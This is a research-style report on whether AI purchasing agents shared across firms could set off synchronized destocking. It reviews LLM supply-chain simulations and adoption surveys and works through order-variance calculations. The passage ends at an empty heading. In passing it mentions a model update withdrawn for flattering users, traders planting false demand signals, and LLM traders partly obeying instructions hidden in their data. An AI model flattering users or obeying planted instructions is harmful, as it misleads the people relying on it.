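Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, tested two pairs of models in a simulated supply chain. The weaker reasoners were DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, and the stronger ones were DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. Some teams had only weaker models or only stronger ones. Others had one stronger model among three weaker ones, placed in each of the four positions in turn. Every team played 32 games of 20 periods, with and without access to one another's stock and backlog. Consumer demand varied randomly between zero and eight units, with a constant average.

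In such a game, a company has no reason to amplify the orders it receives. A simple programmed rule that tracked recent demand showed no significant amplification. The LLM teams did amplify orders, and order variance rose by 74% to 82% in teams made up of a single model. The researchers estimated how each agent's orders responded to its stock and to the goods it had on order. A buyer who counts both properly should cut its next order by the same amount for each extra unit, whether in the warehouse or on its way. The agents gave too little weight to goods on order in every team and in both model families, even when they could see everyone's stock.

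Teams of stronger models did better, with average costs of 487 for DeepSeek-R1 and 751 for DeepSeek-V3. But a single stronger model at the wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer usually lowered its own costs while making orders more erratic and raising the whole chain's costs. Letting the agents see one another's stock and backlog reduced order swings in every team and removed most of this conflict between individual and total costs.

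The LLMs' orders varied less than people's, mainly because the LLMs avoided extreme swings. The average order variance was 1,148 and 8,434 in two groups of human players, compared with 29 to 58 for the LLM teams. The medians were much closer, at 20 to 31 for people and 12 to 23 for LLMs.

Newer models still neglect goods on order, but some do so much less. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested four models from late 2026. GPT-6.1 Terra counted 69% to 90% of its outstanding orders, depending on which company it ran. Claude Opus 5.5 counted 52% to 84% and GPT-6.2 Sol 47% to 80%. Sterman's human players counted 34%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 counted 27% when it ran the importer and 13% when it ran the wholesaler. As the retailer and the factory, it ordered more when more goods were on the way.

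The agents in this experiment could see their outstanding orders in every prompt, so missing information doesn't explain why Sonnet neglected them. Because the models varied widely, the bias in a destocking wave would depend on which model the firms shared.

### Ordering in needless batches

Another shared habit appears in *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), a simulation based on a classroom factory game. Four agents run a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier for 12 periods. Each order takes three periods to arrive, and a company loses any sale it can't fill. Consumer demand stays between 9 and 15 units. In half of the games, a fire stops the supplier's production for three periods. Amar tested three small reasoning models, each with three sets of demand figures, and compared them with two programmed rules.

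The table shows the variance of each company's orders divided by the variance of consumer demand, in games without a fire.

| | Retailer | Distributor | Factory | Supplier | Share of orders that were zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the order received | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0% |
| Order-up-to rule | 5.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 40.9 | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 30.0 | 65.1 | 130.4 | 47% |
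| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 11.7 | 10.7 | 52.4 | 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 13.1 | 60% |

All three LLMs amplified demand, though only DeepSeek did so more than the order-up-to rule at every tier. Much of the amplification came from batching. As the retailer, Luna typically ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units, although consumers bought about 12 in every period. Orders had no fixed cost, so the agents gained nothing by combining them. The agents' written reasons show that they noticed goods in transit. They skipped an order when stock and deliveries looked sufficient, then placed a large one when stock and deliveries no longer looked sufficient.

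Batching hurts suppliers most when many customers order at the same time. A report of weaker demand could synchronize their ordering cycles by leading many agents to decide at once that they have enough stock and skip their next order. This is also an inference, because each of Amar's games had only one retailer.

The figures are unreliable, as Amar stresses. When she repeated games with the same demand and settings, the supplier's ratio in one game went from 8 to 134. In one round of games with Luna, the fire appeared to multiply the factory's order swings about sixfold, while in another it appeared to have hardly any effect. The finding that the LLMs amplified demand is more reliable, because it held in both rounds for the two models she tested twice.

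### What a shared warning does

Of these studies, Joo and colleagues' typhoon experiment comes closest to a common shock. In their simulation, an overseas factory shipped goods through a port to an importer, which supplied a wholesaler, which supplied a retailer. In each game, the same LLM ran all four companies as separate agents. On day 11 of the 40-day game, every company received a warning that a typhoon had a 50% chance of closing the port from day 17 to day 19. On day 15, an update raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%. The researchers ran each model on ten patterns of consumer demand, with and without the warnings.

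Without a typhoon, none of the four models amplified demand. Their orders varied less than consumer purchases at every tier, even though Sonnet ignored most of what it had on order. Amar's results were very different. The agents in the typhoon study knew the range of demand and were shown their outstanding orders as a number, and the models may also have been better. The two studies differ in too many ways to say which of these differences mattered.

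Once the warning arrived, most of the models overreacted. A sensible response is for the importer to add the amount it expects to lose. A 50% chance of losing three days' supply, at four units a day, justifies

0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6 extra units

A chain following this rule would order 14 extra units across all four companies by day 15 if the update pointed towards the port. The factory orders some of these because it must replace what the importer takes. The table compares the LLMs with this rule and shows how the warnings changed the chain's expected costs. For scale, a chain using a standard order-up-to rule cost 593 in normal weather.

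| | Extra units ordered after the warning | Change in expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rule based on the expected loss | 14.0 | −2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 12.5 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 25.7 | +26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.1 | +169 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.8 | +62 |

The increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance. Opus and Sonnet had higher costs on all ten demand patterns. On average the warning didn't help any of the LLM chains, even when the port did close.

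Much of the harm came from companies that had little reason to stock up. The retailer and wholesaler didn't import anything, but they also stocked up when run by Sol, Opus or Sonnet. With Sonnet, the wholesaler's extra orders emptied the importer's warehouse just as the port closed, and the importer's backlog tripled. Each agent's caution was understandable on its own. The Sonnet retailer, for example, typically explained that a possible closure justified ordering slightly more than average demand.

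*ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar response in another simulation, where LLM agents played drug manufacturers, a regulator and a group of hospitals. Warning the hospitals of a shortage before it was confirmed led to more stockpiling and made shortages harder to resolve. According to Joo and colleagues, such early alerts more than doubled stockpiling while total supply hardly changed.

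The responses to these warnings show that several current models overreact to a public message in the same direction, and that copies in different companies do so together. Because the warnings pushed orders up, they don't show how far agents would cut orders after bad news about sales or credit. In the 12 days after the authorities announced that the port would stay open, the LLM chains held 1.3 to 3.8 times as much surplus stock as the chain that followed the rule. Firms with surplus stock need to order less, so a shared false alarm about shortages could cause some destocking later, even without bad news about demand.

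### When the software around the model fails

Some strange orders in these experiments came from technical failures rather than the models' decisions. In Amar's first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 requests and eight of Luna's failed because of limits on output or the number of requests, and the simulation recorded each failure as an order of zero. This increased the apparent bullwhip effect until Amar began to count failures separately. A real purchasing system with the same flaw would skip orders for many clients whenever the AI service they shared went down.

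*The Collaboration Paradox* (Dhar, 2025) simulated a supplier, a manufacturer and a retailer for 150 days, and a programming flaw also explains its best-known result. In one version, the manufacturer ordered for both itself and the retailer. Its stock soared while the retailer ran out, and the supply chain often met less than 5% of consumer demand. Dhar describes this as hoarding by collaborative AI agents, but traces it to software that gave the manufacturer no way to ship the goods to the retailer.

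The comparison is also weak because the chain without AI met only about 11% of demand. In the main experiment, ordinary program code replaced the LLM's written answer and chose settings from three prepared strategies. The study offers little evidence about how LLMs order, but it is a useful warning about how firms connect agents to their stock systems.

### The experiments that are missing

Most of the results come from small or older models in one short chain. Joo and colleagues used current models, but with little reasoning effort and only ten demand patterns. InventoryBench also provides results for current models, but it tests ordering outside a supply chain. In *Bellman Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.559 on it when choosing orders itself and 0.560 when it also saw the recommendation of a standard ordering rule. *SabreAgent* (2026) reports 0.460 for GPT-5 Mini and 0.495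 for Gemini 3 Flash without that recommendation, and a best possible score of 0.866 for a planner who knew the future. The two papers may have used different sets of problems, so the comparison is rough, but even a recent model scored well below the best possible.

No published experiment appears to include many independent buying firms that use the same agent and order from the same suppliers. *ShortageSim* has several competing manufacturers but treats the hospitals as a single buyer. *AIM-Bench* (2025) includes a network of small warehouses that order from a central warehouse or directly from the manufacturer. It measures costs, stockouts and how quickly stock turns over, but not whether separate firms cut their orders together after a common shock.

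No experiment appears to have tested a financial shock that would give agents a reason to hold less stock. The budget caps in the beer game and the ban on credit in *MANGO Arena* limit what an agent can spend, but neither makes cash suddenly more valuable halfway through a game.

Researchers could test this by raising the cost of holding stock for every firm on the same day. In the typhoon game, holding a unit costs 0.5 a day and a shortage costs 1, so the best policy allows a shortage about a third of the time. By the standard formula, the retailer, wholesaler and importer each need a safety stock of about two units on top of 16 units of expected sales. Doubling the holding cost would reduce the best safety stock to roughly zero, so a well-judged response would lower the target by two units, or half a day's sales. An agent that overreacted as strongly as Opus did to the typhoon warning would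 lower it by more than six, and its supplier would lose over a day and a half of orders.

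## How much buying do firms delegate to AI agents, and what could set them off together?

Few real firms give software as much freedom as the agents in the simulated supply chains, which could order whatever they chose. Surveys from 2026 suggest that many companies use AI to forecast sales and manage stock, but that people still approve most of what it proposes. Researchers don't seem to have asked how many firms let an agent change inventory targets, though that number matters most for a destocking wave.

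### From advice to orders

Firms mostly use AI for advice. Among companies that sell both online and offline, 63% use it for demand forecasting and 60% for inventory management, according to MIT CTL's *AI Is "Not Optional Anymore" in Omnichannel Supply Chains*. These figures include machine learning models unrelated to LLMs, and they don't show who makes the final decision. S&P Global reports that businesses widely use AI for tasks such as summarizing and translating, but that only 22% of AI projects aim for full autonomy.

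Far fewer firms run agents that act. Food Logistics reports that in the 2026 survey by MHI, a supply chain trade association, 11% of organizations used such agents in live operations and 42% were still working out a strategy. Many of these agents probably don't buy anything. The software company SAP cites research by the consultancy Hackett Group that found adoption was highest, at 21% of companies, in payables management, which handles suppliers' invoices.

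PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports the strictest limits, based on a May survey of 60 technology executives at large US firms. Every wholesaler, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms let agents look up information but not act on it. Only 5% of retailers let an agent carry out a task, and then only with human approval. The percentages are consistent with about 20 firms per industry, so that 5% may be a single retailer. No firm fully allowed an agent to act alone.

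Some firms have gone further with negotiation. Walmart has used a chatbot to bargain with smaller suppliers over discounts and payment terms. But only 6% of the 240 senior procurement leaders in a survey published by Zycus, which sells purchasing software, already let agents negotiate purchases, though 82% were open to it. Negotiating a lower price doesn't necessarily change how much a firm buys, unless the contract commits the firm to a certain volume.

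There is less evidence on automatic replenishment. Foley & Lardner's *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions* (2026) states that Walmart uses AI agents to restock its fulfilment network without human approval, and that agents run about 40% of the freight forwarder Flexport's operations. The law firm gives no source for either claim. *Agentic AI Cuts Supply Chain Costs at Microsoft and Dow* (Blake, 2026) reports that Microsoft has more than 25 agents in its own supply chain, but the tasks it describes are detecting freight errors and preventing shortages. Ezaki and colleagues note that vendors announced the first commercial agents for finding freight carriers only in 2026.

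Surveys about AI agents may still understate how many orders go out without review. Ordinary planning software has long been able to reorder goods when stock falls below a set level, and a firm that uses it may not count it as AI. Such a firm could start using an LLM for its forecasts without changing who approves its orders.

Delegation could also grow quickly. Hackett's respondents expected their workload to rise by about 10% in 2026 while staff numbers stayed flat or fell slightly (Zeiger, 2026, *AI, Risk and Productivity Pressures Are Reshaping Procurement Priorities*). The vendor ORO Labs says 67% to 84% of organizations plan to deploy agents within two to three years, but vendors have an interest in such forecasts, and plans are often delayed. The wholesalers in the PYMNTS survey all refused to let agents act, yet they were the most likely to name semi-autonomous AI as their goal for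 the next five years.

### Who controls the inventory target?

In 2008, financial executives and general managers usually made the decision to hold less stock. An agent could start active destocking only if someone gave it that authority, but it could cut orders with much less.

Suppose a retailer sells 100 units a week and holds enough stock for four weeks. A gloomy economic report comes out, but the retailer's own sales haven't changed. Its next order depends on what the agent controls.

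| The agent controls | Its response to the report | Next order |
|---|---|---|
| Orders only, with a target of 400 units | None | 100 |
| Orders and the sales forecast | Lowers the forecast to 95, so the target falls to 380 | 80 |
| Orders, the forecast and the weeks of stock held | Also cuts cover by a tenth, to 3.6 weeks, so the target falls to 342 | 42 |

If the agent controls the forecast, it can start reactive destocking in response to a news report. If sales hold up, it will raise the forecast again and order 120 units to refill the stock. If it controls how many weeks of stock to hold, it can also destock actively, which steady sales alone would not reverse.

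An agent that only replenishes stock can't start a destocking wave this way, but it will amplify one and pass it on if managers have set its inventory target in weeks of recent sales.

A finance director who tells an agent to free up cash could unintentionally let it set the firm's stock target. The law firm Foley & Lardner describes a hypothetical agent that cuts safety stock to save working capital, the money tied up in daily operations. The agent relies on outdated supplier data, and the production line stops when demand arrives. Foley & Lardner says the newest systems are designed to adjust safety stock on their own.

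Gibson (2026) reports in *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement* that the research company Gartner surveyed 213 procurement executives at firms with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Only 18% had fully defined when AI can act alone and when a person must approve. The other 82% don't necessarily let agents act without limits, since some may have partial rules or no agents.

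The rules that firms do write may not cover destocking. *Redesigning Supply Chains for Autonomous AI Agents* (Zhang, 2026) recommends controls including spending limits, approved supplier lists and rules for substituting one product for another. A spending limit stops an agent from buying too much, but the agent in the table that orders 42 units instead of 100 is spending less than usual and would stay well within its limit.

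Human approval doesn't guarantee independent decisions either. In the study of ChatGPT outages, private investors placed their own trades, yet share prices moved together less when ChatGPT was unavailable. Purchasing managers who approve hundreds of suggested orders a day may likewise change few of them. If the software suggests the same cut to all of them, their approval would do more to delay a wave than to prevent it.

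### What would the firms share?

Purchasing agents at different firms could share up to four layers: the underlying LLM, the vendor's agent with its instructions and default settings, the outside data the agent reads, and the planning software that holds stock records and calculates orders. Agents from rival vendors can run on the same LLM, so counting vendors may overstate how much firms' purchasing decisions differ.

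*The Innovation Tax* (2026), a paper on AI in US banks, expresses the effect of shared software in a formula:

correlation between two banks' AI decisions = baseline + δ × Dᵢ × Dⱼ × vendor overlap

Here Dᵢ and Dⱼ measure how much each bank uses AI, and δ is the strength of the effect. The formula adds correlation only if both banks use AI and share vendors. It defines how such a link would work but doesn't show that the link is strong.

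It does show why low adoption limits the danger for now. If 11% of firms run agents and adopt them independently, both firms in a randomly chosen pair will have one only 0.11² = 1.2% of the time. At 22% adoption, that rises to 4.8%. Some of those pairs would use different vendors. If four vendors held 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the market, two users would have the same vendor

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 30%

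of the time. These market shares are invented, because reliable figures for purchasing agents are hard to find at any of the four layers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that dependence on a few cloud and model providers creates a single point of failure, but gives no shares for purchasing. Averages across the economy could also hide a small industry in which most buyers use the same product.

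Evidence from finance suggests that the choice of model provider may matter less than the rules and data that agents share. In a simulation of wealth-management agents, *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) found that spreading clients across AI providers did not reduce market-wide selling, but making the agents' automated rules act less in step did. All the agents followed the same four-step procedure and used the same market data and risk models. Similarly, using different LLMs might do little to stop firms from destocking together if purchasing agents from different vendors all reviewed stock on Monday morning and, by default, kept enough to cover four weeks of sales.

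Ross and colleagues also found that, after accounting for price gaps, trading decisions were more alike in pairs of more capable LLMs. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, but the seven models form only 21 pairs, few of them from the same provider, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that a firm could keep its decisions independent by buying the second-best-selling model.

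Firms were using the same planning software long before LLMs, but each could still enter its own lead times, costs and targets. The more of these settings an AI agent fills in, the more the firms' decisions will depend on its defaults.

AI purchasing agents may rely especially on outside data because firms' internal data is often slow. In a 2026 survey of 425 supply chain professionals, 65% of organizations still relied on manual reporting to gather supply chain data, according to the Institute for Supply Management's *ISM and Amazon Business research finds most organizations unprepared*. An agent with last month's stock report and this morning's headlines might rely too heavily on the headlines, which every other agent can also read. No one seems to have tested this.

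### Bad news that reaches everyone

A credit squeeze is the trigger with the clearest precedent, since it set off the cuts of 2008. An agent might see a rise in interest rates or, if it has access to the firm's treasury system, a smaller credit line. The two would have very different effects. When each order has a fixed cost K, a standard formula for the cheapest order size is

order size = √(2 × K × annual sales / h)

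where h is the cost of holding one unit for a year. Suppose holding stock costs 20% of its value a year, including 5% for interest. If the interest rate rises by two percentage points, h rises by a tenth and the best order size falls by about 5%. Planning software that updates h automatically would make this change without anyone's approval. The effect is small, and it applies only to the stock that firms hold because they order in batches. A firm that loses its credit line may have to shed far more, but an agent could respond to that only if it knew about the firm's cash and could lower the target.

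A shared shock can also make agents lose money together more often than their behaviour in calm periods would suggest. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) simulated several firms whose trading agents had learned from similar data. Under stress, the risk of joint losses rose from 39.2% to 79.3%, although the correlation between the agents' holdings stayed roughly the same. The paper attributes the rise to a common stress signal that outweighed the small differences between agents.

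Agents need less access to react to alarming news, because every agent connected to a news service could read it within minutes. An agent that controls the sales forecast could then change its orders without approval. The typhoon experiment is the closest test of this with LLMs. When an update lowered the chance of a port closure, a chain following the expected-loss rule ordered 1.9 units less than normal that day, while the chain run by Claude Sonnet 5.5 still ordered 5.4 units more, as Joo and colleagues report. If agents were equally slow to respond to good news after a scare about sales, they would keep orders low for too long.

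A tariff announcement is unusual because it can synchronize first a surge in orders and then a slump. It gives every importer the same deadline for buying at the lower price. US imports reached a record in March 2025 as companies bought ahead of new tariffs, then fell by about 16% in April. Human managers could have produced this pattern without AI. AI agents could repeat it even without forecasting weaker demand, since each would have good reason to stock up before the deadline and then order little while its firm used up the surplus. They might bunch their orders more tightly than people do if they calculated the same last safe shipping date.

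### Changes made by a vendor

A vendor could also cause many firms to cut orders in a week with no bad news. Suppose it lowers the amount of stock its agent keeps by default from four weeks of sales to three and a half. Even if sales and stock hadn't changed, every client still using the default would cut its next order by half a week of sales. Managers who had approved the original setting might not be asked to approve the new one.

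There appears to be no public record of this happening with purchasing agents. The nearest evidence comes from the beer game, where rewording the stated goal cut one LLM's costs and raised those of two others.

The vendor would bear little of the cost of a destocking wave. Foley & Lardner note that standard contracts typically cap the vendor's liability at the fees the client has paid and exclude indirect losses such as lost production. The clients' suppliers, who would suffer most, usually have no contract with the vendor.

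A model update can change orders even when the instructions stay the same, because the new version may interpret them differently. Such effects can be unintended. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days because it flattered users too much. Slightly low sales forecasts would be harder to notice than flattery. If the new model's forecasts were 2% lower, a client that sells 100 units a week and keeps four weeks of stock would lower its stock target from 400 units to 392, and so order 92 units instead of 100. Each manager would see an ordinary fluctuation, but a supplier whose customers all used the model would lose 8% of its orders that week.

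Such a cut happens once, unless the forecasts keep falling. An update could equally make agents more optimistic or correct an earlier mistake.

### Bad data and outages

When a shared data feed is wrong, even well-designed agents can all make the same mistake. The error could be a false report, a sales index with missing entries, or transactions counted twice. One of Foley & Lardner's examples is an agent that reads duplicated demand data and buys too much. Missing data could instead lead agents to buy too little. If a feed dropped a tenth of recorded sales, agents that controlled the forecast could cut orders without approval, and their clients' own records might arrive too late to reveal the error.

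In April 2013, hackers posted a false report of explosions at the White House from the Associated Press's Twitter account, and US share prices fell by about 1% before recovering within minutes. Investors could check that report at once, whereas a purchasing manager might take weeks to find out that a regional sales index was wrong.

Ross and colleagues gave LLM traders more persistent false information. In every round, all the traders received eight comments claiming that the displayed fair value of an asset was 25% to 30% too high. When LLMs made up the whole market, prices ended up five to seven times as far from the true value as in the baseline. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. The false comments also told the traders to use the lower value, so the experiment partly measured whether LLMs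 obey instructions hidden in their data. Purchasing agents that read supplier emails and news sites could encounter such instructions too.

During an outage, the agents process no information and place no orders. The ChatGPT outages show that one service can fail for many users at once, and in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. If a retailer's agent misses one weekly order of 100 units, it will order 200 the next week to return to its target. The supplier loses no business overall, but if its agent treats the missing order as a fall in demand, it may lower its forecast and buy less from its own suppliers.

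### Who has warned of this?

*AI is going to disrupt supply chains* (Zagorin, 2023) makes the most direct argument. Zagorin imagines a food manufacturer whose agent watches satellite images and buys more bananas when a hurricane approaches. Several competitors have given their agents the same command, so when a hurricane appears, they all buy at once, and the resulting shortage makes companies and consumers buy still more. If the storm turns out to be weak, the agents have caused a shortage for nothing. Zagorin adds that traders could set off such agents deliberately by creating false signals of demand.

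In a second article, for SupplyChainBrain, Zagorin compares the danger to a bank run. A model built to predict a rush for some product could start that rush by buying ahead of it. Zagorin founded Arkestro, which sells purchasing software, so he was warning about his own industry, though he might also benefit if buyers looked for a more careful vendor.

He describes agents that follow the same rule and react to the same input, and the typhoon experiment later produced a mild version of this. He writes about panic buying and doesn't discuss destocking, but the same logic would apply if several firms told their agents to hold less stock whenever the risk of recession rose. Suppliers would notice simultaneous destocking first, as a drop in orders, whereas a banana shortage would be visible in shops.

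Other warnings are more general. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) describes a possible "flash crash" beyond finance, in which huge numbers of agents each do their job properly but together cause harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that agents built on similar models could converge on the same strategy without collaborating, and that correlated behaviour among humans, by contrast, is always intentional. The destocking of 2008 is a counterexample to the claim about humans, since firms cut their orders in the same months without agreeing to.

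There seems to be no published reply to Zagorin. In *The Bullwhip Effect, Supply Chain Management, and AI Agents* (2026), the consultancy Argano takes the opposite view without addressing his argument. It expects agents to dampen the bullwhip effect by analysing live data and coordinating responses across all tiers. Argano advises on new software, so it has reason to be optimistic, but sharing stock data did reduce order swings in the experiments with LLM teams. Firms that bought the same agent without sharing such data wouldn't get this benefit.

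## How large a wave could shared agents produce?

Nobody has yet seen many AI purchasing agents cut their orders together, so any estimate of the size of such a wave must use assumed numbers. Simple calculations can show how much the size depends on the number of firms involved, the speed of the cut and the length of the supply chain, but they can't predict what would happen.

### Many buyers, one supplier

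Having many customers protects a supplier from swings in demand only while their orders are largely independent. The formula that Ross and colleagues applied to AI agents' errors also works for orders, and it shows how quickly this protection shrinks as orders become more correlated. The table gives the standard deviation of the average order as a percentage of s, the standard deviation of each firm's orders.

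| Correlation between orders | 10 customers | 1,000 customers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 33% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 32% |
| 0.3 | 61% | 55% |

If customers' orders are independent, a supplier that grows from 10 customers to 1,000 cuts the variation in its total orders, relative to their average, by nine tenths. If the correlation between customers' orders is 0.3, the extra 990 customers barely reduce that variation.

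This variation costs money. Corbett and Rajaram (2003), in *Aggregation of Uncertainty and Multivariate Dependence*, show that when a firm serves several sources of demand from one pooled stock, its inventory costs rise with the correlation between those sources. They extend earlier proofs for normally distributed demand to any distribution, which matters here because a sudden collapse in orders isn't normally distributed.

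Shared software wouldn't push the correlation between firms' orders to 1, because Long and colleagues found that copies of one model order differently even when they face the same demand. Firms without the agent also reduce its effect on the average order. If 200 of 1,000 firms use an agent that gives their orders a correlation of 0.3, and all other orders are independent, the standard deviation of the average order is about 11% of s, roughly a fifth of what it would be if every firm used the agent.

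The formula can fail badly as a warning sign because it relies on correlation, which measures how orders move together over a long period. Imagine 1,000 firms that each order about 100 units a week, with orders that vary independently by a standard deviation of 20 units. Once in five years, their shared agent misreads some news and cuts every order by 50 units for a week. Over the five years, the correlation between two firms' orders is only about 0.02, and the average order has a standard deviation of about 3 units. A supplier would see little risk in these figures, even though its orders fall by half in one week. To estimate how bad such a week could be, one has to calculate the effect of the cut directly.

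### All orders on the same day

Firms can hurt a supplier without buying any less if they all order at the same time. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang analysed this in the third theorem of their 1997 paper. In their model, each of N firms sells an average of m units a day, with variance v. It orders once every R days and replaces whatever it has sold since its last order. The variance of the supplier's daily orders depends on how the firms' ordering days fall:

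- Nv, if the same number of firms order every day
- Nv + m²N(R − 1), if each firm orders at random times
- Nv + m²N²(R − 1), if all firms order on the same day

If 100 firms each sell an average of 10 units a day, with a variance of 9, and order every five days, their supplier receives orders for an average of 1,000 units a day, whatever the timing. The standard deviation of daily orders is 30 units if the firms spread their orders evenly, about 202 if they order at random times and about 2,000 if they all order together. If they all order on Monday, the supplier receives orders for about 5,000 units that day and none for the rest of the working week. With 100 firms, the standard deviation is about ten times as large under simultaneous ordering as under random ordering. This ratio grows with the number of firms and reaches about a hundred with 10,000.

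Planning software already produced this pattern in the 1990s. Lee and colleagues note that most assembly plants with a monthly planning cycle ran such software and sent their orders at almost the same time. Some manufacturers received more than 70% of a month's orders in its last week. Salespeople who rushed to meet quarterly targets added to the bunching.

A supplier can prepare for orders if it knows when they will come. Chen and Gavirneni (2007), in *Simulation of Scheduled Ordering Policies in Distribution Supply Chains*, simulated a supplier with two to five retailers under 6,400 combinations of costs, capacity and demand. They compared ordinary ordering, in which retailers could order whatever they wanted in every period, with two schedules that let each retailer choose its order in only one period of each cycle and gave it a fixed quantity in the others. When all the retailers chose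 their orders in the same period, total costs fell in 1,307 of the 6,400 cases, and the supplier had unlimited capacity in 969 of those. When capacity was tight, the rush of orders in one period usually raised the supplier's costs by more than the quiet periods lowered them.

When the retailers took turns ordering instead, the supplier saved the most if the retailers' sales moved together. In one example, taking turns cut the supplier's costs by 4% when sales were independent and by 67% when they were perfectly correlated. The timing of orders therefore matters most in conditions like those of a downturn, when most firms' sales fall together.

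Firms whose orders regularly bunch together still buy as much as they sell, so bunching alone isn't destocking. But a shared timetable determines when firms act on bad news. If 100 agents review their inventory targets on the last day of the month, a gloomy report on the 10th has no effect on orders for almost three weeks, and then the supplier receives 100 smaller orders at once. If the review dates were spread across the month, the supplier would see the first cuts within a day or so and have time to slow production.

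### How cuts add up along the chain

A supplier far from the consumer also absorbs the stock cuts of every tier in between. In a simple example, a retailer buys from a wholesaler, which buys from a manufacturer, which buys from a component maker, which buys from a raw-material producer. Consumers buy 100 units every week. The first four firms each hold four weeks of sales, or 400 units, and each cuts its stock by 10%, or 40 units.

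The table shows each firm's orders if all four cut in week 1. The last column instead shows the component maker's orders if the retailer cuts in week 1, the wholesaler in week 2, and so on.

| Week | Retailer | Wholesaler | Manufacturer | Component maker | Component maker if firms cut a week apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
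| 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The raw-material producer loses 160 units of orders either way, equal to the total stock the four firms shed. If they cut at once, its orders stop for a week and recover to only 40 units the next. If they cut a week apart, it keeps 60% of its orders throughout.

The difference matters because production takes time to change. If the producer needs two weeks to slow its plant, it makes 200 units in that time in both cases. After simultaneous cuts, it has sold 40 and has 160 unsold. After staggered cuts, it has sold 120 and has 80 unsold, and can match its output to orders from then on.

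For simplicity, these figures assume that firms continue to expect sales of 100 a week, that goods arrive without delay, and that every order passes up the whole chain within the week. They also assume that firms count everything they have on order, which LLM agents often fail to do, as Joo and colleagues point out.

The result depends most on how fast orders travel. Suppose each firm sees its customer's order a week after the customer placed it. If all four firms cut in week 1, the component maker's cut reaches the producer immediately, the manufacturer's a week later and the retailer's in week 4. The producer receives orders for 60 units a week for four weeks, just as it did when the firms cut a week apart and orders travelled instantly. But if each firm makes its own cut in the week it first sees its customer's smaller order, all four cuts reach the producer together, and it receives no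 orders one week and orders for 40 units the next.

So the dip is deepest when cuts from different tiers reach the supplier together, and cuts decided at the same time don't always arrive at the same time. Agents that process orders as soon as they come in would shorten the delays between tiers and make simultaneous cuts more damaging. Within a single tier, cuts made in the same week reach the supplier in the same week, because its direct customers are all one step away.

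Delays also matter less when firms cut slowly. If each of the four firms spreads its cut over ten weeks, the producer's orders fall to 84 whether or not each order takes a week to reach the next firm. The delay only makes the decline and recovery more gradual. In 2008, firms reduced their stocks over months, so a week or two between their decisions would have made little difference.

### How many firms, and how fast?

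Not every firm would use the agent. If the same share of firms uses it in each tier, and every supplier serves a typical mix of customers, the producer's weekly loss is

(cut per firm × number of tiers × share of firms using the agent) / number of weeks

as long as no firm would have to order less than zero. The table shows the lowest weekly order that reaches the raw-material producer when users of the agent cut their stocks by 40 units and other firms change nothing.

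| Share of firms using the agent | All cut in one week | Cut spread over 4 weeks | Cut spread over 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84 | 96 | 99 |
| 25% | 60 | 90 | 97 |
| 50% | 20 | 80 | 94 |
| 100% | 0 | 60 | 88 |

The first row overstates how many firms share a purchasing agent today, since only 11% of organizations in the MHI survey used AI agents for any purpose. Even if all of these agents came from one vendor and could change inventory targets, a one-week cut in those targets would cost the producer 16% of a week's sales, which many suppliers would consider a bad week. If half of all firms used the same agent, that cut would almost shut the producer down.

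Matching the Lehman Wave of 2008 would be harder, and its length would be much harder to reproduce than its depth. In the 250-day chain used to illustrate that wave, every firm cut its stock by 12% over three months, and the supplier at the top lost a third of its sales. If only a quarter of firms had the agent, it would have to cut their stocks by 48% over the same period to cause the same loss. Alternatively, it could make the 12% cut in about three weeks. The supplier would still lose a third of its sales during the cut, but the total loss would be 7.5 days' worth of sales instead of 30.

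For any one supplier, the relevant figure is the agent's share among its own customers. If a maker of specialist resins sells 80% of its output to four paint companies that all use the same agent, that share is 80%. Shares should be weighted by how much each customer buys, since one large retailer can matter more than a thousand small ones. The effects of different tiers add up. In the example, the producer would lose at most 40 units if only retailers used the agent and the firms in between merely passed on the orders they received.

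A firm's policy partly determines how quickly it moves towards its new target. Fransoo and Udenio describe short adjustment times as "nervous" behaviour, which gets a firm to its target quickly but makes its orders more variable. Long adjustment times are "relaxed" and favour stability. If all four firms in the chain closed a quarter of the remaining gap each week, the producer would receive orders for 60 units in the first week, then 70, then about 78. It would still lose orders for 160 units in total, but it would receive some orders every week.

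An order-up-to rule adjusts as fast as a rule can, because it closes the whole gap with the next order. That makes sense for a buyer who pays nothing for changing its orders abruptly. Suppliers bear most of the cost of sudden changes, so a vendor that trained its agent only to reduce its clients' own costs would have little reason to make it adjust more slowly. This is an inference, and a vendor could easily build in a slower adjustment.

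### When other firms mistake the cut for lost demand

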